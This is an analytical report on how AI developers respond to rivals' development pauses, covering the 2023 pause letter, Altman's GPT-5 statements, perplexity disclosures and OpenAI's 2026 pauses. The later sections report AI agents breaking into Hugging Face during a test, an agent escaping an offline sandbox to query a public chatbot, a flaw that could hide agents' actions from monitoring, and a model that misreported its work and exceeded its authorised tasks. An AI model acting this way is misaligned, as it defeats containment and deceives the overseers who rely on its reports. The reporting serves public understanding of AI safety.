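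This reasoning risks being circular, because it is easy to conclude that a country needed something from the fact that it refused to give it up. The argument is safer where the evidence came before the choice, as when the Soviets spent many months preparing their test site before Moscow decided to resume testing. Six cases are also very few, and people remember dramatic successes and betrayals better than halts that changed nothing.

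### Where the comparison with companies fails

Governments can pause for a long time without losing customers. Gorbachev kept up his nuclear testing moratorium for well over a year while the United States continued testing. Military and political opponents could press him to resume, but a company that withholds a model also has to explain the lost revenue to investors, who can sell their shares. Investors seemed to accept Anthropic's six-week delay, but they might be less patient with a year-long halt.

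A country could also fall behind in one weapon and still be safe. Both superpowers kept enough nuclear weapons to deter an attack during every test moratorium, so a rival's cheating could harm them without leaving them defenseless. An AI company has no such deterrent, and its customers can switch to a better model within days.

The most important difference may be that a lead in AI could compound. Skipping a battleship in 1906 left Britain one ship short, which it could make up by ordering more in 1909. A new AI model can help its developer build the next one faster. If the pace of progress doubles every year for everyone, a company that comes out of a pause three months behind and stays three months behind will find the gap in capability twice as large a year later. If progress compounds like this, a rival has more to gain from using a pause than Germany had from one missing British ship.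 But if progress depends mainly on how many chips a company can buy, a paused leader with enough money could recover much as Britain did.

Third parties may also matter more in AI. France and China refused to sign the 1963 treaty and later tested weapons in the atmosphere, but neither was close to overtaking the superpowers, so the treaty survived. In AI, a third company close to the frontier could pass both the leader and a rival that had matched its pause.

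## What did AI companies do after the 2023 letter asked for a pause?

In the arms races, one government stopped and the others had to choose a response. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks from new technology, tried to get every leading AI developer to stop at once, and none agreed. Its open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, dated 22 March 2023, called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. OpenAI had released GPT-4, then the strongest language model on the market, eight days earlier. The letter asked for a public and verifiable pause that included "all key actors", and for governments to impose a moratorium if companies couldn't arrange the pause quickly.

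Under the pause the letter requested, companies could have kept selling their products, doing research and training any model weaker than GPT-4. The pause would have stopped OpenAI's main line of work, while a company that was well behind could have kept improving its models up to that limit.

In *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), the Future of Life Institute's staff said they thought a ceiling on model size was safe because six months was too short for anyone to catch up. They also believed the labs would like a pause but felt pressure to keep training larger models, and that a public commitment by all of them would remove that pressure. This is the assurance game again, with the letter as a way for all the labs to pause together.

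### The fear that China would carry on

Many people in and around the American government objected that foreign rivals would take advantage of a pause. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, said a pause would "simply benefit China", according to Prakash (2023), in *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt doesn't support a 6-month A.I. pause*. He thought people might be understating the dangers of AI, and he worried about a race to the bottom in which companies released models they didn't understand, but he wanted the industry to agree on its own guardrails. He evidently trusted American companies to restrain one another far more than he trusted Chinese companies to join them.

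Military officials made the same prediction. At a congressional hearing on 30 March, General Paul Nakasone, the head of US Cyber Command, warned against a pause, MeriTalk reported. In DefenseScoop's *Pentagon CIO and CDAO* (2023), the Pentagon's chief information officer, John Sherman, said potential adversaries overseas would not stop. Craig Martell, its chief digital and AI officer, said the United States would lose its leadership if it stopped for six months. Martell also said he was "scared to death" of generative AI, mainly because people would trust it too much, but he still didn't want to slow it down.

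Senator Mike Rounds was slightly more open to a pause. He told Fox News that he would worry about one unless China showed evidence of doing the same (*Elon Musk, tech leaders call for major halt to AI systems*). At a Senate Armed Services Committee hearing on 19 April, he asked three witnesses whether competitors would even consider a pause.

Jason Matheny, head of the think tank RAND, thought a verifiable international pause would be "close to impossible" to negotiate. He preferred to slow China by restricting its access to advanced chips, as the United States had begun to do in October 2022. Josh Lospinoso of the security company Shift5 expected adversaries to keep developing AI and the United States to lose its technical lead and its influence over ethical norms. Shyam Sankar of Palantir asked what a six-month pause would change, other than giving the adversary an advantage. Shift5 and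 Palantir sell technology to the military, so both men have an interest in faster adoption, but Matheny, who has no such interest, largely agreed with them.

The officials mostly discussed a pause by the United States alone, whereas the institute had asked all the key developers to pause. They would say that without verification, a joint pause becomes a unilateral one. That is a reasonable worry, but none of them offered evidence of how close China was. Martell's fear of losing the lead within six months makes sense only if the lead was about that short. Baidu had launched its chatbot, Ernie Bot, in March, and Prakash reports that it disappointed investors so badly that the company lost $3 billion in market value.

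Google had enormous resources and a long record in AI research, but it did not announce a model that it claimed could beat GPT-4 until December 2023, almost nine months after GPT-4's release. It is therefore hard to believe that Baidu would have caught up in six months. The institute was probably right that nobody would catch up completely. But a leader can lose six months of its lead and still be ahead, and the institute did not address that loss in its answer.

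Max Tegmark, an MIT professor and the institute's president, thought the China argument was overhyped and that lobbyists used it to derail regulation. He told Albergotti (2023), in *Author of 'pause AI' letter reflects on its impact*, that the Chinese Communist Party had cracked down on its own technology companies more than America had because it feared losing control. That fear may lead Beijing to regulate chatbots strictly, but it is weaker evidence that Beijing would stop developing AI during an American pause.

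### Objections to the terms

Sam Altman of OpenAI said the letter lacked technical nuance about where a pause was needed, and added that his company was not training a successor to GPT-4 at the time, according to SiliconANGLE (2023). He had an interest in the matter, but the criticism was fair. The institute didn't define "more powerful than GPT-4". Its staff suggested using training computation as a proxy and setting a threshold, but they gave no figure. OpenAI had not disclosed how much computation GPT-4 took, so a rival trying to comply would have had to guess what the limit was.

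Bill Gates asked who could stop, whether every country would agree to, and why they should. He doubted that asking "one particular group" to pause would help (Pringle, 2023, *'It won't solve the challenges'*). Microsoft, which Gates co-founded, had invested a further $10 billion in OpenAI in January 2023, so it stood to lose more than most companies from a halt at GPT-4's level.

Podcast hosts asked Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, why he couldn't simply email his engineers and tell them to take a break. According to Fortune (2023), he asked what that would mean if others weren't doing it, and said there was no effective way to pause without governments.

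Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that advanced AI could kill everyone, did not sign the letter because he thought it asked for too little. He still wrote in TIME that a six-month moratorium would be better than none.

### Who supported it

The letter had 27,565 signatures by early May. The signers included Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, and Stuart Russell, co-author of the field's standard textbook. Two heads of AI companies, Emad Mostaque of Stability AI and Connor Leahy of Conjecture, also signed, as did three researchers at Google's DeepMind.

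The executives who signed had less to lose than those who didn't. Neither Stability AI nor Conjecture had a model near GPT-4's level, so the pause would not have required them to stop anything important. They could still have been sincere, and Leahy had made AI risk the purpose of Conjecture. But competitors could learn very little from their signatures about whether they would hold back themselves, because the pause would have restricted only other companies. The DeepMind researchers who signed were asking their own employer to stop, which is more persuasive, although one of them, Victoria Krakovna, had co-founded the institute that published the letter.

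Two months after the letter, many of the AI leaders who had not signed it signed a 22-word statement calling for reducing the risk of extinction from AI to be a global priority. Fortune (2023) reported that Altman headed the signatories. The statement included no request for companies to do anything. Altman and his fellow executives were willing to say that their technology might be catastrophic, but the difference between the two documents suggests that they would not accept a limit on building it.

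### What the companies trained and released

Google announced a new language model, PaLM 2, in May and said its next model, Gemini, was already in training. Anthropic released Claude 2 in July. A week later Meta released Llama 2, which other companies could download and build on. OpenAI kept adding to GPT-4 and in August began selling a version of ChatGPT to large businesses.

Most of this was within the letter's terms, even though no company had accepted them. PaLM 2, Claude 2 and Llama 2 were not generally more capable than GPT-4, and the institute had not asked anyone to stop selling products. Google's Gemini was the clearest exception. The Decoder's *GPT-5 is "nowhere close," says OpenAI chief Sam Altman* (2023) noted in May that OpenAI had no plans to train GPT-5 for six months, and therefore expected Google to have the most powerful system by the end of the year. OpenAI did most of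 what the institute had asked, although its chief executive had criticised the letter, while Google, which had been behind OpenAI, went furthest beyond the letter's limit.

Journalists judged the six months the letter had asked for by how much AI work went on. Axios' *The great AI "pause" that wasn't* (2023) reported that the work was "still charging ahead", and Gizmodo (2023) joked that the supposed pause had been more like a firing gun, as Meta and Amazon shifted resources into AI.

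AI companies were already hurrying before the letter appeared. Microsoft had built OpenAI's technology into its Bing search engine, and Google had introduced its own chatbot, Bard, whose early errors temporarily cut billions of dollars from the company's market value. Projects and budgets approved in January or February would have produced new models in the summer with or without the letter. There is no good evidence that anyone sped up because of it.

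### Did Musk sign in order to catch up?

People accuse Elon Musk more often than any other signatory of wanting the pause for his own benefit, and the dates give the accusation some support. He incorporated his own AI company, xAI, in Nevada on 9 March 2023, thirteen days before the date on the letter, and signed without disclosing it. In April he said he would build a rival to ChatGPT called TruthGPT, and in July he announced xAI publicly.

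Musk would also have gained from the letter's terms. If every company had obeyed from 22 March to 22 September, OpenAI would have had to postpone any training run larger than GPT-4's by up to six months. A new company with no model could have hired researchers, bought chips and trained its first systems the whole time, because nothing it could build in six months was likely to pass GPT-4. Musk's company xAI released its first chatbot, Grok, in November 2023, and in the company's own tests it scored above GPT-3.5 and below GPT-4. A pause would have brought Musk much closer to OpenAI, but he would still have been behind.

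But the institute's staff wrote the letter, with advice from outside experts including Bengio and Russell. According to its FAQs, the other signatories learned of it only when the institute asked them to sign. Musk had donated to the institute, which gives some reason for suspicion, but nothing in the public record shows that he chose the terms. He had also been warning about AI for almost a decade. And if Musk expected companies to ignore the letter, as Tegmark later said he himself had, signing was a poor way to gain time.

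The dates show that Musk had a conflict of interest, but not that it motivated him. He could easily have dealt with the suspicion by disclosing the new company and promising that it would wait too. Pringle noted at the time that it was also unclear whether Tesla, Musk's car company, would pause its AI work.

He did not catch up by exploiting a pause, because nobody had paused. He started before the letter and continued after it, as he probably would have done without it.

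### Why the letter tells us little about matching

The institute asked all the developers to pause together, but none went first, so no company had to decide whether to match or exploit a competitor's pause. OpenAI's decision not to train GPT-5 came closest to a pause, but Altman didn't present it as a response to the letter or invite other companies to copy it.

The refusals don't reveal the companies' preferences either. Even if Google had preferred a joint pause with OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, it would have kept training unless it was very confident that all three would stop, and hardly anyone in March 2023 would have been that confident. It would also have kept training if it had simply wanted to win.

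Pichai would have given the same answer whether he feared being the only one to stop or wanted a polite way to refuse. He could have made his motive clear by publicly offering to pause if named competitors did the same. He would have lost little if they refused, and they would have been under some pressure to explain why. Instead he said that governments had to be involved, which was probably true but committed Google to nothing in the meantime.

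The reactions are better evidence of what people expected from rivals than of how rivals would have responded. Sherman and Lospinoso expected adversaries to continue, Rounds wanted proof that they wouldn't, and Pichai implied that other companies might not stop. Those expectations were largely untested, because none of these people could point to a leading AI developer that had stopped and been overtaken.

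### How people have judged the letter since

The Future of Life Institute's account of its aims has changed. Its FAQs of March 2023 said the "central hope" was that companies would pause and work out how to proceed more safely. In September, Tegmark said he had never expected an immediate pause and that his key goal had been to make people feel safe discussing whether to slow down. Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn gave a similar reason in the institute's *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (2023). They may well have thought this from the start, but campaigners would also be tempted to say it after companies had ignored their main request.

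The letter's organisers had some success with the second aim. Axios judged that the letter had helped make it normal to express deep fears about AI, and that the organisers might be winning a longer fight. But Gary Marcus, a psychologist who had signed, complained after six months that there had been a lot of talk and no new laws.

A year after the letter, *The Pause Letter* (Aguirre, 2024) listed government actions that had followed it: an American executive order, a declaration by 28 countries at a British summit and the European Parliament's approval of the EU's AI Act. It is difficult to say how much the letter contributed to these. The European Commission had proposed the AI Act in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, but the American and British measures came together quickly during the months of public alarm after the letter.

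Anthony Aguirre, the institute's executive director, wrote that the companies had not paused and if anything had sped up. He concluded that they had shown "beyond all doubt" that their main commitment was to speed and competitive advantage, and that lawmakers would have to impose safety from outside. The claim about their commitment is too strong, because companies that were merely afraid of stopping alone would have behaved the same way. His recommendation doesn't depend on that claim, since a binding rule would help companies that want a joint pause but can't trust one another, and would restrain those that don't want one.

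In September 2026, while arguing for slower development himself, Amodei wrote that pausing "made little sense back then" because nobody could have used the time well. The models of 2023 couldn't act coherently in the world or deceive people to any significant degree, and he compared studying their alignment to learning human psychology from experiments on bacteria. At the Senate hearing, Sankar had raised much the same issue, and Matheny had doubted that anyone could use a pause effectively.

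Amodei is right that researchers can learn more about dangerous behaviour from models that display it. But he also ran one of the companies that the institute wanted to restrain, so he had an interest in arguing against a pause when others were asking for one. There was also useful work to do that didn't require stronger models. Matheny told the senators that the strongest argument for a pause was that American labs needed to improve their cybersecurity so that adversaries couldn't steal their models. Anthropic gave investors much the same reason for its own delay in 2026.

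## What happened when labs said they were not training a larger model?

Between April and June 2023, Sam Altman told three audiences that OpenAI was not training GPT-5, the expected successor to GPT-4. He was describing his company's plans rather than making a promise, and there is no public evidence that any rival slowed down in response. In November he told the Financial Times that OpenAI was working on GPT-5.

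### Three denials and a confirmation

Altman spoke first, on 13 April, by video link to an event at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). He said an earlier version of the pause letter had claimed that OpenAI was training GPT-5. "We are not and we won't be for some time," he added (AIwire, 2023). He also said OpenAI was doing other things on top of GPT-4 that raised safety issues the letter had left out.

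He didn't explain how long "some time" was. The Decoder thought the other things he mentioned were probably plugins, which let GPT-4 use the internet and run code. OpenAI also had a version of GPT-4 that could handle images, but only selected people could use it. A rival watching only for GPT-5 could have missed months of improvements to GPT-4.

At the same event, Altman predicted that the era of "these giant models" would end and said OpenAI would make its models better in other ways. Meyer (2023), in *OpenAI's Sam Altman says giant A.I. models are over*, noted that GPT-4 had reportedly cost $100 million to train. OpenAI therefore had a financial reason to look for cheaper methods, whether or not it cared about the letter.

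Altman repeated the denial under oath on 16 May, when Senator Josh Hawley asked whether he would pause development for six months. OpenAI was "not currently training what will be GPT-5" and had no plans to do so in the next six months, he said, according to Tech Policy Press' *Transcript* of the hearing. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Some quotes from Tuesday's Senate hearing on AI* pointed out that having no plans to train a model is different from planning not to train it, and that neither is a firm commitment. The oath made it risky for Altman to lie about his plans, but it didn't prevent him from changing them later.

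He also told the senators that OpenAI had found nothing that would make it afraid to train its next model, which ruled out the explanation most likely to make a rival cautious. He said the company would probably have to pause at times because it didn't understand something, but that it hadn't reached such a point yet. He rejected a "calendar clock pause" and preferred audits and safety standards that a model would have to pass before training. In June he gave a more ordinary reason for the wait, saying that OpenAI still needed new ideas for GPT-5 and was "nowhere close" to starting.

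On 13 November, SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI reveals new details about its AI development roadmap and fundraising plans* (2023) reported that Altman had confirmed OpenAI was working on GPT-5 and hoped to raise more money from Microsoft. The six months he had mentioned to the senators would not end for another three days, and a commenter on the LessWrong post wondered whether he had chosen the date deliberately. But working on a model can mean designing it or collecting data, so he may have kept to his testimony. Each statement suited its audience, since the senators in May were considering regulation and by November he was trying to raise money.

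### How people interpreted the denials

There is better evidence of how journalists and politicians interpreted Altman's remarks than of how his competitors did. AIwire reported that some people took them to mean that GPT-4 might be the last big breakthrough from OpenAI's approach, which would suggest that the company had slowed down because it was stuck.

Others had reason to doubt OpenAI's CEO when he said the company wasn't training GPT-5. Morgan Stanley had claimed in February, based on Nvidia's chip sales, that GPT-5 was already in training. Nobody outside OpenAI could settle the disagreement. A reader of Slashdot's *OpenAI's CEO Says Company Isn't Training GPT-5 and 'Won't For Some Time'* (2023) thought the question hardly mattered, because GPT version numbers mean as little as the numbers on iPhones.

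The senators weren't reassured either. Altman had just testified under oath that OpenAI had no plans to train a larger model, but neither Richard Blumenthal nor Cory Booker gave this any weight. Blumenthal warned that the rest of the world wouldn't wait, and Booker said, "Nobody's pausing. This thing is a race."

Google had already announced that it was training Gemini by the time Altman testified, so his testimony can't have prompted the project. His remark at MIT a few weeks earlier is also an unlikely cause, since a model of that size takes a long time to prepare. Amazon unveiled its Titan language models in the same week as the MIT event, and Elon Musk had reportedly bought thousands of Nvidia chips to build his own model. Both efforts must have begun before Altman spoke.

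If a rival believed Altman, it could still have used his testimony to plan. He told the senators that OpenAI had waited more than six months to release GPT-4 after training it, and leaked data suggests that the training took about three months. If OpenAI started GPT-5 no earlier than mid-November 2023 and followed the same schedule, GPT-5 wouldn't come out before about August 2024. Google would have had about fifteen months to launch Gemini before then.

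Google kept training during that time. It could have tested Gemini more carefully or hurried to take the lead, but there is no public evidence that its managers weighed these options, or that they saw Altman's statements as reassurance, weakness or misdirection.

We know slightly more about how OpenAI, the leader, responded to Google. Altman kept his public position after Google's announcement, telling the senators days later that OpenAI had no plans to start training GPT-5. He may have thought OpenAI's lead was safe, or he may have lacked the ideas and chips to respond.

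### Why the denials bound OpenAI so little

If OpenAI was not ready to train GPT-5 anyway, Altman gave up nothing by saying the company was not training it. A company that fully intended to race would have said the same while it waited for chips or new ideas.

Altman could have said something harder to take back, such as a promise not to start a training run larger than GPT-4's before a certain date and to tell the senators if he changed his mind. Instead, he named only a model, and OpenAI decides what to call its models.

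OpenAI's later releases show why the name "GPT-5" was a poor guide to how much computation a model would use. In February 2025 the company released GPT-4.5, trained with far more computation than GPT-4, and GPT-5 followed that summer. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, the research organisation Epoch AI found that GPT-5 used less pretraining computation than GPT-4.5. If Altman had promised never to train GPT-5, he would have ruled out the smaller pretraining run while still allowing the larger one.

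Companies have since become more explicit about how little they are promising. In 2023, Altman left his listeners to infer that he had made no commitment. In its 2026 prospectus, Anthropic cautioned that the call to pace the frontier "does not describe our own model development or release timelines", as Zvi Mowshowitz noted on his blog, thezvi.

### The chatbot Anthropic held back

Anthropic gave up more than Altman did in 2023. Early in 2022, it trained the first version of its chatbot, Claude, and kept it for safety research instead of releasing it. It disclosed this only later, according to a Reuters report that Inside Retail reprinted. Holding back a working product could have been a costly signal if competitors had known about it.

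OpenAI seems to have heard about Anthropic's chatbot but not about the company's restraint. In mid-November 2022, Altman heard rumours of the project and told his staff to release a competing product as fast as they could, and they had two weeks to do it. OpenAI launched ChatGPT on 30 November, although its officials had at one point considered waiting until March 2023 to release a chat assistant alongside GPT-4.

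Reuters based this account on four anonymous sources, more than three years after the event. An earlier report supports part of it. Writing about two months after the launch, Roose (2023) described the same two-week deadline in *How ChatGPT kicked off an AI arms race*. He added that the order confused some employees, who had spent the year working towards GPT-4. The claim that Altman was reacting to Anthropic depends more heavily on Reuters' sources.

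ChatGPT's launch also complicates the example of caution that Altman gave the Senate. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023 after holding it back for more than six months, so it must have finished training it by mid-September 2022. It rushed out ChatGPT in the middle of that wait. Competitors would have seen OpenAI as patient if they judged it by GPT-4, but as determined to be first if they judged it by ChatGPT.

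In this case, OpenAI was reacting to Anthropic's progress and didn't know that Anthropic had paused. If Anthropic had announced in the spring of 2022 that it had a chatbot and didn't intend to release it, Altman might have felt less pressure in November. But he would also have learned months earlier that a small rival had a working product it could launch at any time, and he might have hurried even more. To reassure him, Anthropic would probably have needed to promise not to launch first, and he would have needed to believe it.

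Holding back a model appears to have set Anthropic back. It released Claude a few months after ChatGPT and, according to Reuters, spent about three years catching up with OpenAI. The late start can't explain that whole period, because OpenAI also had more money and a famous product. Holding back one model also didn't commit Anthropic to holding back the next. In late 2025 it released a powerful update to Claude Code, its programming tool, and OpenAI moved more resources into its own coding product, Codex.

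OpenAI therefore reacted to Anthropic's progress at least twice. Anastasios Angelopoulos, who runs the AI benchmarking company Arena, told Reuters that whenever Anthropic releases a model, people bet that OpenAI will soon follow, and vice versa. There is much less evidence that either company reacted to what the other held back.

### The stall that nobody chose

In November 2024, journalists reported a slowdown that no company had announced or wanted. Three sources told Reuters that the major labs were having trouble with ever-larger training runs, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI co-founder Sutskever predicts a new AI "age of discovery"*. The runs cost tens of millions of dollars and often broke down, and it could take months to learn whether a model worked.

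All three leading American developers seemed to be having trouble with their next models. OpenAI had been training a model called Orion to succeed GPT-4, but it improved on GPT-4 by far less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. Google's next Gemini model was falling short of the company's expectations. Anthropic was late with Claude 3.5 Opus and had removed the promise to release it "later this year" from its website. Understanding AI's *It's the end of pretraining as we know it* collected these reports, which came mainly from The Information and Bloomberg.

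After the bad news, the companies kept trying to improve their models by turning to test-time compute, which lets a model use more computing power to work through a problem before it answers. OpenAI had already built its o1 model this way, and Reuters reported that Anthropic, xAI, Meta and Google DeepMind were trying similar methods.

The clearest evidence of a competitor's reaction comes from Anthropic. Around late 2024, Amodei moved researchers to this kind of reasoning model after seeing OpenAI's early success, three people told Reuters. He was copying that success, not taking advantage of OpenAI's trouble with Orion. In public he revealed little, saying that "at some point there's going to be an Opus 3.5" without committing to a date.

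Much like the drug companies in Krieger's study, AI developers became warier of a method they shared with struggling rivals and put more effort into another. But each also had disappointing results of its own, and may not have needed its rivals' bad news to change course.

The analysis firm SemiAnalysis disputed that there had been a failure. It claimed that Anthropic had finished Claude 3.5 Opus, that the model had performed well, and that the company was using it privately to produce training data and help train the smaller Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It hinted that OpenAI was doing the same with Orion. Anthropic had a good commercial reason to work this way, since it charged $75 per million output tokens for its earlier Opus model and $15 for Sonnet. If it could transfer most of a large model's ability to a small one, it had little need to sell the large one.

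SemiAnalysis didn't prove its claim, and sources for Bloomberg and The Information disagreed with it. But if the claim was right, a competitor that took the missing Opus model as a sign that Anthropic was stuck would have been badly mistaken.

A limited supply of chips also explains part of the slowdown. Each GPT model had used roughly 100 times as much computation as the one before. According to Transformer, Epoch's Josh You estimated that OpenAI had about 500,000 graphics processors at the start of 2025. Continuing that trend with GPT-5 would probably have taken around half of them for three months. Josh You called that "pretty irresponsible", because OpenAI also needed the chips to serve customers and run experiments. He and his colleagues expected the growth in pretraining to resume with GPT-6, once companies had built more data centres.

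### What OpenAI's perplexity scores add

For years outsiders could only estimate how much OpenAI's pretrained models were improving. OpenAI then published its own measurements in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, which International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) dates to 22 November 2026. In it, chief scientist Jakub Pachocki reported the perplexity of the company's models since GPT-3.5 and proposed that developers agree on limits based partly on that measure.

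Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Researchers test the model on text that they kept out of its training data. For each token, they record the probability p that the model gave to the one that actually came next. Over N tokens,

log-perplexity = −(1/N) × the sum of ln p

and perplexity is e raised to that number. Suppose a model gave a probability of 80% to one correct token and 20% to another. The values of −ln p are 0.22 and 1.61, so the log-perplexity is 0.92 and the perplexity is 2.5. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it had been choosing among two and a half equally likely tokens.

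OpenAI tests its models on a collection of its own code. The table includes a Microsoft model tested on the same code. The last column converts each score into the typical (geometric mean) probability that the model gave to the correct token, assuming the companies use natural logarithms, as is usual.

| Model | Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 37% |
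| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 40% |
| Microsoft's MAI-2 Base | 0.819 | 44% |
| An OpenAI model of 2026 | about 0.76 | 47% |

Small differences in score accumulate over a passage. A model scoring 0.76 would typically give a correct 100-token passage about three million times the probability that a model scoring 0.91 would. Pachocki writes that when OpenAI moved to a model scoring about 0.76, it began producing groundbreaking results on open problems in mathematics.

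Most of that gain is recent. Mowshowitz points out on thezvi that OpenAI's scores barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. This fits Epoch's finding that GPT-5 used less pretraining computation than GPT-4.5. Mowshowitz concludes that, apart from the larger GPT-4.5, OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from later training stages and the move to reasoning models. Altman's forecast at MIT, that OpenAI would improve its models by means other than size, therefore described the next two and a half years well, but anyone who took it as a sign of restraint was wrong.

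OpenAI's pretraining began improving quickly again with GPT-5.3. Pachocki attributes the 2026 acceleration mostly to long-term research and investment in computing power, and less to AI automating the work. A rival that decided in 2024 that pretraining had reached its limit would have had to revise that judgement within about two years.

The flat stretch may be partly an artefact. After GPT-4, OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens, and Mowshowitz reports a concern that the scores don't correct for this. If the new tokenizer splits the same code into 10% fewer tokens, each token carries more information and is harder to predict. A model exactly as good as GPT-4 would then get a worse score, about 1.01 instead of 0.91, so a model with an unchanged score could be a real improvement. Toby Ord, a philosopher who writes about AI progress, also suspects that the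 shape of the graph is an artefact, though Mowshowitz doubts it. OpenAI admits that its test set is small.

The measure also misses much of what competitors care about. Pachocki acknowledges that reasoning step by step greatly increases what a model can do without lowering its perplexity. If OpenAI had published its scores in late 2024, Google and Anthropic would have seen that its pretrained models had hardly improved since GPT-4. They might have concluded that OpenAI had stopped making progress, just as it was demonstrating a new way to improve its models with o1.

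Developers usually treat these scores as trade secrets, according to the Hindustan Times, and Pachocki admitted that publishing them gives competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's position. In Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model, such knowledge can make a race more dangerous when rivals are close. But figures that outsiders can eventually compare are harder to fake than a statement about plans.

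Microsoft followed OpenAI by publishing its own perplexity score. The two scores are directly comparable because Microsoft, a long-standing partner, has access to OpenAI's test data and uses the same tokenizer. Few other companies could publish a directly comparable score. Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, says labs with different tokenizers would need another unit of measurement, and Google DeepMind researchers caution that a low score doesn't prove a model is accurate, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*.

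Microsoft matched a disclosure, but disclosing doesn't require it to train more slowly. Anthropic had not published a score when Mowshowitz called on it to do so, but it had just listed its shares, and the legal quiet period runs until 14 December. So competitors can't yet infer from its silence that it rejects the measure or has something to hide.

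## What did rivals do while OpenAI paused in 2026?

In 2026 OpenAI stopped work already under way and told the public, whereas Altman's denials in 2023 had only described the company's plans. On 7 August it slowed the release of a model called Astra. Its four main American rivals, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, all released new models between then and the end of September. Anthropic and Meta also slowed parts of their own work, but there is no public evidence that either did so because OpenAI had.

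### What OpenAI stopped

OpenAI began slowing down after its agents broke into Hugging Face during a test in July. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company says it immediately stopped running frontier models on its research computers wherever the models could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It soon restored a more limited way of running code, then reviewed the rest of the work piece by piece to decide what could safely resume.

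Astra gave OpenAI a second reason to slow down. On 7 August, OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the "Critical" level for cyberattacks under its Preparedness Framework, an internal policy on dangerous capabilities. A model at that level can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. The policy had committed OpenAI to pausing development at that point, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), so the company was partly following its existing policy.

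On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had paused RL training for two weeks on its latest models intended for release and was still holding back its largest planned RL run. Fortune called this the first time OpenAI had paused any part of its development over safety. Smaller training runs continued. OpenAI described the two-week pause in the past tense, so it was probably over before any rival could respond.

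OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August and disclosed this four days later in *Path to Astra* (2026), where it also confirmed that Astra had reached the Critical level. The company was still holding back some smaller experimental runs.

The next pause began with a training task on 20 September, in which an agent had to find information about the author of a blog post using only an offline copy of the web. The agent discovered that the system for looking up internet addresses could still reach the live internet, and used that system to send questions to a public chatbot. After the chatbot correctly answered a test question about the capital of France, the agent sent it 18 more questions. Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) reported that staff manually stopped the run about two and a half hours after a reviewer acknowledged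 an alert.

OpenAI then paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models until it had closed the gap and tested its defences again. It also gave up training the model involved, which is a more convincing sacrifice than delaying it, though how much OpenAI lost depends on how far the training had got.

OpenAI resumed RL training and internal use of its frontier models on 1 October, "11 days" after the pause began, according to a statement quoted in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. That count starts on 20 September, but OpenAI decided on the wider pause only after stopping the first run, so most of its frontier work probably stopped for less than 11 days.

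| What OpenAI held back | When the public learned of it | When it ended | When the public learned it had ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| RL training of models meant for release | 18 August | Probably before 18 August | 18 August |
| Largest planned RL run | 18 August | 28 August | 1 September |
| Training, testing and tool use of its most capable models | By 27 September | 1 October | 23 October |

OpenAI waited more than three weeks to announce the October restart, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). A rival that read about the pause on 27 September and relied on OpenAI's announcements would have believed for 26 days that training was paused, although it resumed after four. A rival trying to catch up would have overestimated how much time it had, and one trying to match the pause would have been holding back for a competitor that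 had already resumed.

Outsiders also had little independent evidence that it was safe to resume. OpenAI said it had tasked teams of its own agents with breaking out of their restricted environments and had fixed the flaws they found. On 22 October METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, reported further weaknesses from a review earlier in the year, including one that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told the two groups that it had patched every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

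On 28 September, during the second pause, OpenAI said it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). The company had planned to launch it in October. In tests, the model was more deceptive than its predecessor, sometimes misreporting what it had done, and tended to go beyond the tasks it was authorised to perform, according to Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*.

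Israel National News' *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards* reported that OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna the week before, and that a spokesperson said more would follow soon. Rivals therefore had no long gap in OpenAI's releases to exploit.

### What rivals could read into the pauses

OpenAI gave detailed safety reasons for pausing, but Siegler noted that cynics might suspect it of cutting spending before going public, or of running short of computing power. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reported that in September OpenAI stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan because demand for Astra was straining its capacity. By then, however, OpenAI had restarted its largest run and launched a popular model, both of which needed chips, so the September shortage is weak evidence that the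 company was short in August.

OpenAI may also have paused to keep its staff. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that more OpenAI researchers would have left without the pause, and several senior safety staff already had. If he is right, a rival whose researchers were less worried would have been under less pressure to pause.

The announcements may have alarmed rivals as well as reassured them. OpenAI said publicly that it was pausing and that its next model, Astra, was far better at hacking than its last one. A company that sped up in August might therefore have been reacting to Astra rather than to the pause.

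### Anthropic slowed down too, but probably not in reply

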